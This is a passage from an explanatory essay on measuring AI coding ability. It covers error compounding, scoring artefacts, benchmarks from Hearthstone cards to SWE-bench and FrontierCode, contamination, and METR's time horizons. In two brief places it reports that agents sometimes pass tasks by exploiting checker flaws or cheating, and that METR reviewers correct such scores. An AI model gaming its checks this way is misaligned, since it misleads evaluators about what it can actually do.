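where T is the 50% length. With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The agents had a k of about 0.6 and humans about 0.37. For the agent with a ten-hour 50% length, a k of 0.6 would cut the 99% length from nearly nine minutes to about half a minute. But METR's usual curve fits the data slightly better and gives 99% lengths about twenty times longer than this one does, so Ord calls them "deeply uncertain". Anyone who needs 99% reliability can learn very little from a 50% trend about when they will get it.

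The failure rate may only appear to fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on easy tasks and a 10% chance on hard ones, and half the tasks of every length are hard. It then completes 63% of ten-minute tasks and 47% of twenty-minute tasks. A single constant rate that gave 63% at ten minutes would give 39% at twenty, so the agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on, even though its failure rate is constant within each task.

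Zhao gave models chains of small sums in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it had to continue to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 32 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it ended at 48. The biggest cause seemed to be that longer tasks came with longer lists of numbers in which the models had to look things up. These were small models on an artificial task, but the result goes against the independence assumption. If the same step is harder inside a longer task, predictions based on error rates from short tests will overestimate how long a task the system can do.

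Sinha and colleagues found another cause by inserting wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were no less affected. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, so it is not inherent to long tasks.

Errors can easily spread in programming, since each change builds on earlier ones. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose multiplying the success rates of individual steps to get a baseline. If an agent has an 80% chance of making each of four independent repairs, it should complete all four 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, something about the longer job is causing the extra failures, and further experiments are needed to find out what. The paper cites ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs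 in the same project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each fix started from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to work on top of their own earlier changes.

An agent can also do better than the baseline by noticing and fixing its mistakes. Suppose it makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 90% of those errors. Its uncorrected error rate is then 0.1%, and its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693, even though it gets steps right the first time no more often than before. If it learns to catch and fix 95% of its errors, the length doubles again. A good set of tests, or running the program and reading the error messages, can therefore increase task length as much as a much better model would.

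Task length can still grow exponentially despite these complications, but the pace may differ. Suppose the error rate per step rises in proportion to the length of the task. Halving all error rates then makes the 50% length only 41% longer, so it takes two halvings to double it. Growth is still exponential, but the doubling time is twice as long. Growth would stop being exponential only if the penalty for length, or the agent's skill at recovery, changed over the years.

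### Jumps that come from the scoring

The scores in the table's 1,000-step column could easily be mistaken for a breakthrough, especially by a developer who tested only the first, third and fifth systems and saw 0%, 8% and 54%. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses the same arithmetic to explain the "emergent abilities" of larger models. When every part of an answer must be correct, the score rises more abruptly for longer answers as accuracy on each part improves.

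They had two kinds of evidence beyond the arithmetic. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, both of which gave no partial credit. They also made jumps appear in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

Schaeffer and colleagues also blamed small tests. A system that can solve 0.2% of tasks will score zero on a 100-task test about four times out of five, and people will say it lacks the ability. When the researchers generated more arithmetic questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

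Later work has accepted part of this. Besides the jumps that remain under partial credit, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points to sharp changes inside the models. Statistical measures can also miss a jump. In an example from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The index that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps is 8.5 for this series, below their threshold. Converting the scores to odds doesn't remove the jump, since the odds roughly double twice and then rise 36-fold.

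Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, changing only the random starting point among models of the same size, and tested them on sums longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned to do this and a group that had not. The split remained under a continuous score. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, apart from an abrupt change at the minimum size needed to learn the skill. A developer who trains one model at each size will see a sudden jump even though the chance of success changes gradually. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that some abilities also arrive abruptly during training, at unpredictable moments, when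 a model learns which parts of its input to attend to.

For code, finer scores have made progress more predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 sets of training data. Scores based on the probabilities that models gave to the right answers made results on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems, over 80% predictable from training runs with 0.01% of the target computing power. This method is easier to apply to short problems than to whole programs. A whole program may have thousands of acceptable versions, and a model can give a low probability to the one in the answer key while writing another that works.

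A jump in scores that comes from the scoring method can still be real to users, who have no use for a program that almost runs. A developer who wants to know whether the next model will be better needs scoring that gives partial credit, because it shows improvement long before models can write programs that run.

### Choosing a unit for a decision

A unit is suitable if equal steps on it are worth about the same to the person making the decision. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the code every few hours anyway and wants it to be right as often as possible at each check. Her benefit can't grow beyond a 100% pass rate, so the pass rate on tasks of that length is a good unit for her. The other wants to hand over the longest job he can at a tolerable risk, so task length suits him better. Even if they use the same agents, the first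 engineer will see progress level off while the second sees it continue.

When failures are costly, it's better to count failures than successes. If an agent handles 10,000 invoices a year, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is a gain of only 0.9 points, but it cuts mistakes from 100 to 10. Going from 50% to 51% is a slightly larger gain in points, but it only cuts mistakes from 5,000 to 4,900.

A 50% success rate is useful if attempts are quick to check. Suppose a job takes a programmer two hours, and she can check an agent's attempt in ten minutes. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, she needs two attempts on average and spends twenty minutes checking instead of two hours doing the job. If each check takes an hour, she saves no time. Retries help less than this suggests, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in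 which repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

A decision about replacing human work depends on how agents compare with people, who also fail more often on longer tasks. In METR's data, as Ord notes, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and a little over 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks. An agent could therefore match people on twelve-hour tasks while succeeding far less than half the time, which would put its 50% length well below twelve hours. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that lengths at a fixed success rate probably understate how fast agents are approaching human level for this reason, though it acknowledges that the human baselines need to be better.

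A buyer with a particular job in mind doesn't need a single headline number. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats the whole curve of success against task length as a fuller summary than the 50% point, and finds that a different model from METR's predicts success better overall. The owner of the small firm needs only one point on that curve, the chance of success on a job as long as her reminder program. Once that chance is high enough for her, another doubling of the task length AI can handle won't help her unless she has a bigger program in mind.

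## The record of test scores for writing code from descriptions, 2016 to 2026

Most published measurements of this skill are pass rates. They go back about ten years, but no single benchmark was useful for that whole time. Researchers drop a benchmark once it is saturated, meaning the best systems score too high to be told apart. Sometimes they drop it sooner because they find its scores misleading.

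### Trading cards

*Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation* (Ling, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2016) introduced a trading-card dataset of the kind listed in Eckersley and Nasser's tracker. It pairs 665 cards from Hearthstone and 13,297 from Magic: The Gathering with the code that implements each card in an open-source version of the game. A game designer writes the card and a programmer implements it, so the card serves as a plain-language specification.

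The Hearthstone card "Divine Favor" lets a player draw cards until she holds as many as her opponent. The system received the card's name, numbers and text, and had to produce a short piece of Python. The programmer's version subtracts the size of the player's hand from the size of her opponent's and draws that many cards. A loop that draws one card at a time until the hands are equal would work just as well, but it would count as wrong because the code had to match the programmer's exactly. Ling and colleagues knew this was a problem, but they didn't test the code by running it because some cards have random or conditional effects, which are hard to check that way.

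Their system matched 4.8% of the Magic cards in the test and 4.5% of the Hearthstone cards. The test had only 66 Hearthstone cards, so 4.5% is three cards. One of those three, "Madder Bomber", has the same effect as "Mad Bomber", a card in the training data, except for the amount of damage.

Ling and colleagues also reported BLEU, a partial-credit score from machine translation, which overstated how well systems did. A method that returned the code of the most similar training card scored 62.5 out of 100 on Hearthstone without a single exact match, while their system scored 65.6. Much of the code is presumably the same from card to card, so copying any similar card gets most of the credit.

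Researchers kept using both scores on the same cards the next year, as in *Abstract Syntax Networks for Code Generation and Semantic Parsing* (2017). A prediction in *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation* (2017) shows the kind of error that partial credit can hide. The card "Hellfire" deals 4 damage to all characters, but the model's code dealt 3 damage to the opponent's minions only. The code looks like a proper Hearthstone card, but a player would quickly notice the mistake.

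The card task also left out most of what makes programming hard. Each card runs inside a game that people have already written, and its text follows conventions shared with hundreds of other cards.

### Short problems with automatic tests

Scoring a program by running it avoids the problem with "Divine Favor", because the loop and the subtraction give the same result. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete. A system reads a description, averaging 293 words, and writes a Python program. The program counts as correct only if it passes every test, and the problems used for scoring have about 21 tests each.

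The best model, GPT-Neo, solved 1.12% of the problems overall, 3.9% of the introductory ones, and none of those from competitions. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that syntax errors, which stop a program from running at all, were "decreasing exponentially" as models improved. One component of the skill was therefore already improving exponentially while the overall score was barely above zero, which is roughly what we would expect if the success rates of the component skills multiply.

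Some of those early successes were false. A few problems had only two or three tests, and a program that must answer "YES" or "NO" can pass two tests by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the 18 such problems that GPT-Neo had passed and found nine wrong programs. GPT-Neo had passed only 56 of the 5,000 test problems (1.12%), so about one in six of its successes was false. The researchers considered this negligible because nine is a tiny share of all the problems.

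Two months later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The system gets a function's name and a short description and must write the function. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero, so 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

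Chen and colleagues also let the model try repeatedly. If it writes n programs for a problem and c of them are correct, the chance that a random selection of k programs contains at least one correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The average over all problems is called pass@k. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex reached 70.2%. Repetition helps most on problems that a model rarely solves. Codex had a 0.5% chance per attempt on one of the published examples, which becomes about 39% with 100 attempts.

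Making 100 attempts only helps, though, if there is a way to tell which one is right. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of problems in one attempt. Using the tests to choose from 100 attempts raised this to 77.5%, while using the model's own probabilities raised it to 44.5%, about a sixth of the gain.

HumanEval tested only single functions with clear descriptions. By 2024 the leading models were solving about nine in ten of its problems, so it was hard to tell them apart by their scores.

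### AlphaCode and the value of many attempts

AlphaCode, which DeepMind introduced in February 2022, took repeated attempts much further. It worked on competition problems, which come with a long description and a few example inputs and outputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes three steps:

1. Generate an enormous number of varied candidate programs for the problem.
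2. Run them on the example inputs and discard those that give a wrong output.
3. Group the survivors by how they behave on further inputs, and submit a program from each of the largest groups, up to a small limit.

Suppose only one candidate program in 10,000 is correct. Among 100,000 candidates, about ten will be correct, and the chance of having none is under one in 20,000. If 90 wrong programs also pass the examples, a random pick from the programs that pass is right 10% of the time. But the ten correct programs all give the same outputs, while the wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways. If the passing programs are grouped by their outputs and no more than five wrong ones agree, the largest group is the correct one.

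AlphaCode ranked in the top 54% of more than 5,000 participants on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, which put it at about the level of the median competitor. *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) also gives its estimated rating of 1238, which put it in the top 28% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. The two percentages differ only because they compare AlphaCode with different groups of people, so a rank alone is a poor measure of progress.

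*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) reports that AlphaCode solved 20.36% of introductory problems and 7.75% of competition problems on APPS. The year before, GPT-Neo solved 3.9% and 0%. Some of the gain came from a better model and some from extra attempts at each problem. Extra attempts help only when there are examples to filter them with, and the small-firm owner's six-word request about late payers includes none.

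### Bugs in real projects

Contest problems are self-contained, whereas most programming involves changing existing code. *SWE-bench* (2023) took 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives an "issue", which is a user's bug report or feature request, and the project's code from before the fix, which it has to edit. Researchers score the edit by running tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and by checking that nothing else has broken. The model doesn't see these tests.

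Claude 2, the best model, solved 45 of the tasks (1.96%). Many failures came from issues that were too vague or tests that rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on that set was 80.9%.

The rise from 2% to 81% in under two and a half years is the steepest in this record, but the two figures come from different tests. Dropping the faulty tasks raised scores without any improvement in the models, as did better tools. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified*, its description of how it runs the benchmark, that results improved significantly when it upgraded its test setup in February 2026 and reran key models.

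SWE-bench left out large changes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined a sample in which the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. SWE-bench also did not measure whether a project's own programmers would accept the code, which was the main subject of METR's study.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI said it dropped SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create, because many of the remaining tasks had faulty tests and models had seen some of the answers (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

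OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail if its function had another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the description had left out. In one case, the human fix had resolved three issues. The model was given only one of them but had to pass the tests for all three.

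That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If OpenAI's count is right and nobody could solve those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without such knowledge was 83.6%.

Contamination means that a model's training data included test problems or their solutions. OpenAI first noticed it in its models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a setting of that name might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which it could only have learned in training.

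To see how widespread memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task. All three had memorized some tasks in detail. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited the text of a task and its fix. The test didn't measure how many of the models' successes depended on memory.

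The faults and the contamination make each other worse. Skill helps a model little in guessing an arbitrary name such as `edit_only`, but the model may recall the name if the answer was in its training data. Once models can solve nearly all the fair tasks, they can raise their scores further only on the unfair ones, where recall matters most.

It also becomes impossible to tell from the published scores how fast progress was. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looks like a slowdown. If the highest possible score is 100%, the failure rate fell by about a quarter. If it is 83.6%, failures on solvable tasks fell from 8.7 to 2.7 points, or by more than two thirds, so progress on those tasks was still fast. But 31 remembered tasks would be worth 6.2 points, enough to account for the whole rise.

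### Longer jobs

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI found some contamination there too, but it was less frequent, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. SWE-Bench Pro still scores single changes to a project, so other benchmarks test whether an agent can sustain work on a longer task.

SWE-Milestone, which Peng and colleagues discuss, consists of 98 stages of development in seven projects. Reported scores are about 80% or higher when agents start each stage from correct code, but the best score is 38.03% when they have to continue from their own earlier work. On one project, a single agent's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Some of this drop is expected, because an error in one stage can make later stages fail. ChainSWE, the series of bug fixes mentioned earlier, gives a better idea of how much the flaws in agents' own earlier code matter. Of 663 failures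 on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix when they started from correct code.

The SWE-Clar tasks go further, since an agent has to build a whole piece of software for a client. The agent could also ask questions, so GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to compare with any score for fixing bugs.

A bigger job isn't always harder, because detailed instructions can make it manageable, and many benchmarks provide them. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gives an example from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must write a faster version of part of a software library. The instructions, which are more detailed than most clients' requests, list what to include and leave out, which unusual inputs the hidden tests will cover, and the required speed, 5,000 times that of the original.

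### Code that a maintainer would accept

Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode, gives agents shorter instructions and judges more than whether the program works. Lu, Pan and colleagues presented the first version, with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, in *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026). The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, spent more than 40 hours on each task and listed what they would insist on ("blockers") and what they would only prefer. An agent that fails any blocker gets zero for the task. Otherwise it gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. Programs check most of the criteria, and a language model judges style.

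In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go to the file. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution failed, although it would have passed an ordinary test of the output.

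Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These imply about 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50. The same model could therefore have appeared to be close to saturating the benchmark or failing most of it, depending on which third of the tasks Cognition had published.

Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) on 27 October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1, and it has 43% more blockers. Some blockers cover things an agent should work out for itself, for example that a reported bug also occurs in a similar part of the program. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

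The share of its work that maintainers would accept may differ from its 49.1% score. A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of solutions that clear them all should be at least as high as the score. But no maintainer looks at the solutions, so the score depends on how well the written criteria capture what a maintainer would say. Outsiders can't easily check this because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI labels that version "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*.

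An even newer benchmark, FrontierCS 2 from the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether AI agents can improve on the code from published research. Its creators took the code behind 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that contained each paper's main contribution (Faisal, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, 3 December 2026). An agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that does better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48. A model that remembers the deleted code has some advantage, but reproducing that code isn't enough to pass.

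### Whether the scores can form one curve

The table gives the score of the main or leading system when each benchmark appeared.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hearthstone cards, 2016 | Code identical to the programmer's | 4.5% |
| APPS, May 2021 | Program passes every test | 1.1% |
| HumanEval, July 2021 | Function passes every test | 28.8% |
| SWE-bench, 2023 | Edit fixes the issue and breaks nothing | 2.0% |
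| FrontierCode, June 2026 | Meets the maintainer's blockers (weighted score) | 51.8% |
| FrontierCode 2.0, October 2026 | The same, with stricter criteria | 45.5% |
| FrontierCS 2, December 2026 | Beats the researchers' own code | 58% |

A test's launch score depends mostly on how hard its designers wanted to make it, so the large drop in these scores between 2021 and 2023 doesn't show that AI got worse at programming. Still, beating published researchers is a far more demanding standard than reproducing the code for a trading card, and agents met it more than half the time in the week the test appeared.

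A proper link between two benchmarks needs systems that have taken both. Cognition published scores for eight models on FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0. If 2.0 were simply harder by a fixed amount, every model's odds of success would fall by the same factor. In fact the odds for Claude Opus 5.5 fell by a factor of 1.4 and those for Kimi K3, an open model, by 3.7. (This treats the weighted scores as if they were pass rates.)

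Statisticians who compare different school exams have a way of handling this. They give each exam a difficulty b and a sharpness a, and each candidate an ability θ, so that the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with the exam as the opponent. A sharper exam spreads the same candidates further apart. The eight models fit this pattern quite well. The logarithms of their odds on the two versions have a correlation of 0.94, and a given gap in these logarithms on 1.1 becomes about three times as wide on 2.0. SWE-2 fits worst, coming third on 1.1 and sixth on 2.0, so the two versions don't measure exactly the same thing.

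Researchers can link many benchmarks into a single scale this way if enough models were tested on more than one of them. Like Elo ratings, this scale can show whether progress was steady or sped up, but not whether ability doubled.

Linking scores across tests also fails for the early systems. The 2016 system could write code for trading cards but couldn't attempt a GitHub issue, so it can't be placed on the same scale as later systems. GPT-3 scored zero on HumanEval, which shows only that its ability was below the range the test could measure. A curve for the whole decade would need a common measure that doesn't depend on which systems took which test. The main candidate is the time each task takes a person.

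### How much of the rise is real

Contamination could in principle explain much of the rise in scores, because every public benchmark eventually ends up in some model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand for this reason. They had found more than ten public collections of solutions to problems from Codeforces, which is also a source of problems for APPS. But contamination can't explain differences between models on problems that were new to all of them, as HumanEval's were in 2021, when Codex solved 28.8% and GPT-3 solved none.

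FrontierCode provides similar evidence for 2026. Its tasks come from public projects, so models may remember some of the original code. But in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, which makes a remembered answer less useful. The leading models still score over 40%. Models with only the skill of 2023, when the best of them fixed 2% of GitHub issues, would be very unlikely to reach that score from memory.

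Faulty tests don't explain the rise well either. Some reject correct solutions, which lowers scores, especially for good systems. Tests that accept wrong solutions do raise scores, but they matter most when real successes are rare. The nine false passes on APPS made up a sixth of GPT-Neo's successes, but would be under 1% for a system that solved a quarter of the problems. So loose tests inflated early models' scores proportionally more, unless later models got better at exploiting them. Gains from better tools, such as Epoch AI's new test setup, are real for anyone who uses an agent, though they aren't improvements in the model.

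These explanations matter much more over short periods. Memorization, a new test setup or a few dozen faulty tasks can each move a score by several points, as much as the leading models on SWE-bench Verified gained in half a year. Scores like these are therefore good evidence that systems in 2026 are far better at writing code than those of 2021 or 2023, but much weaker evidence about whether progress sped up or slowed down from one half-year to the next.

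## Measuring progress by how long a task takes a person

Human working time can put very different tests on one scale. Implementing a trading card, for example, takes a programmer less time than fixing a bug in a big project. METR proposed rating AI systems this way in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Ord analyzed these time horizons with his half-life model.

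### From a set of tasks to one number

METR starts by choosing tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, uses 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as a factual question about the syntax of a programming language. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes two of the longer ones. Writing code for a graphics chip to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours, and fixing the control software of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip takes about thirty. Every task comes with full instructions and an automatic checker.

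METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three programmers succeed in one, two and four hours, that is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. A fourth who gives up after six hours isn't counted. METR typically has about four attempts per task, but for 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

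METR then turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and letting it work in a loop, and runs the agent six times on each task. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the checker, so reviewers look through suspicious runs and correct the scores. Testing one model takes at least a week or two.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

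ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is higher for more capable models, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. This is the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, with the length of the task in place of the opponent's rating. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is

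t₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

At 80% the odds are four to one, which gives

t₈₀ = 2^((α − ln 4)/β).

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. From 25 to 137 minutes is 2.45 doublings, and the log-odds of success fall by ln 4, or 1.39. So β is about 0.56 and α about 4.0, which together determine the rest of the curve.

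| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

The curve is quite flat, so doubling the horizon raises the success rate at a given task length only moderately. A model with GPT-5's β and twice its horizon would succeed on 64% of tasks the length of GPT-5's horizon, up from 50%, and on 39% of eight-hour tasks, up from 26%. Someone who uses the model for one kind of job would notice the improvement but probably wouldn't call it twice as good.

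The same formula would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long an agent can work on its own. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes. An agent may also keep running all weekend and have a horizon of only ten minutes.

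The 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average across different tasks, so the agent's chance on a particular one can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The person in the comparison is also a newcomer. METR's tasks come with everything needed to do them, so that people and agents start on equal terms, and METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer. Matching a freelancer is a lower bar than matching a programmer who already knows how the small firm stores its invoices and might do in forty minutes what takes the freelancer two hours.

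METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR's tasks are also much cleaner than most paid work.

The length of a task also depends on what counts as a single task. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A real multi-hour task might be debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones would understand.

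### From two seconds to a working week

The table shows the 50% horizon for models from GPT-2 to those of 2026. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, it gives METR's original estimate, then the estimate based on the January 2026 tasks.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | about 40 minutes |
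| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 h 17 min, later 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 h 49 min, later 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The increase from two seconds to twelve hours is a factor of 21,600, or a little over 14 doublings in seven years, about one every six months. A pass rate on a single set of similarly difficult tasks could not have tracked progress over this whole range, because it would have started near 0% or ended near 100%.

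The average hides a change of pace, or at least an apparent one. METR's doubling times get shorter as the starting date gets later.

| Models included | Set of tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
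| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Leading models, November 2026 | November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR fitted a straight line, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which accelerates until it reaches infinity at a definite date, to the results for models released from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. It pointed out that growth may not be speeding up, because a one-time jump with OpenAI's o3 could explain the difference, with progress near its old pace afterwards.

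That was a reasonable reading in August 2025, but later results have made it less likely. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from 3 hours 34 minutes to about 12 hours, doubling every three and a half months. A single pair of models is weak evidence, since Opus 4.6's horizon could plausibly be as short as 5.3 hours, which would make the pace slower than the historical one. But in the November 2026 update the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months, and a one-time jump in the spring of 2025 would not keep the pace high for another year and a half.

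METR's original plot showed a doubling every seven months, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original figure as four months. Four months is closer to METR's later estimate for models since 2023. A reader who took it as the starting point would wrongly conclude that the pace had barely changed since the plot first appeared.

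### How the choice of tasks changes the pace

The doubling time depends heavily on which tasks are used, as METR's January 2026 revision shows. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly to fix confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that agents could pass by cheating. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The two models came out 29 months apart, so the old estimates imply a doubling every 6.2 months (4.7 doublings in all) and the new ones a doubling every 4.9 months (5.9 in all).

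METR considers the new task set better overall, but thinks its tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so have a slightly different trend. The revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 by nearly a fifth, so a difference of that size between two sets of tasks can't show whether AI progress has changed speed. For the same reason, comparing the 3.6 months (about 110 days) in the November update with the 89 days from January can't establish a slowdown.

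In January, METR also switched to different software for running the agents, and it tested five models on the old tasks with both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. METR found a statistically significant difference in scores for only two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3. For the others, including Sonnet 4.5, the change may be noise, so rerunning the test can apparently move a model's time horizon by about a third.

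*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, introduced the third set of tasks. The set adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Some of the open-ended tasks require judgment that an automatic checker can't provide. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, so the "working week" figure is largely based on expert opinion.

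### Running out of long tasks

METR had little choice about adding longer tasks. Time horizons have no maximum for scores to bunch up near, but Lee explains that their uncertainty explodes as a set of tasks nears saturation. METR finds the horizon from the point where a model's successes turn into failures. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, that point lies somewhere beyond them, and there are few failures from which to estimate it.

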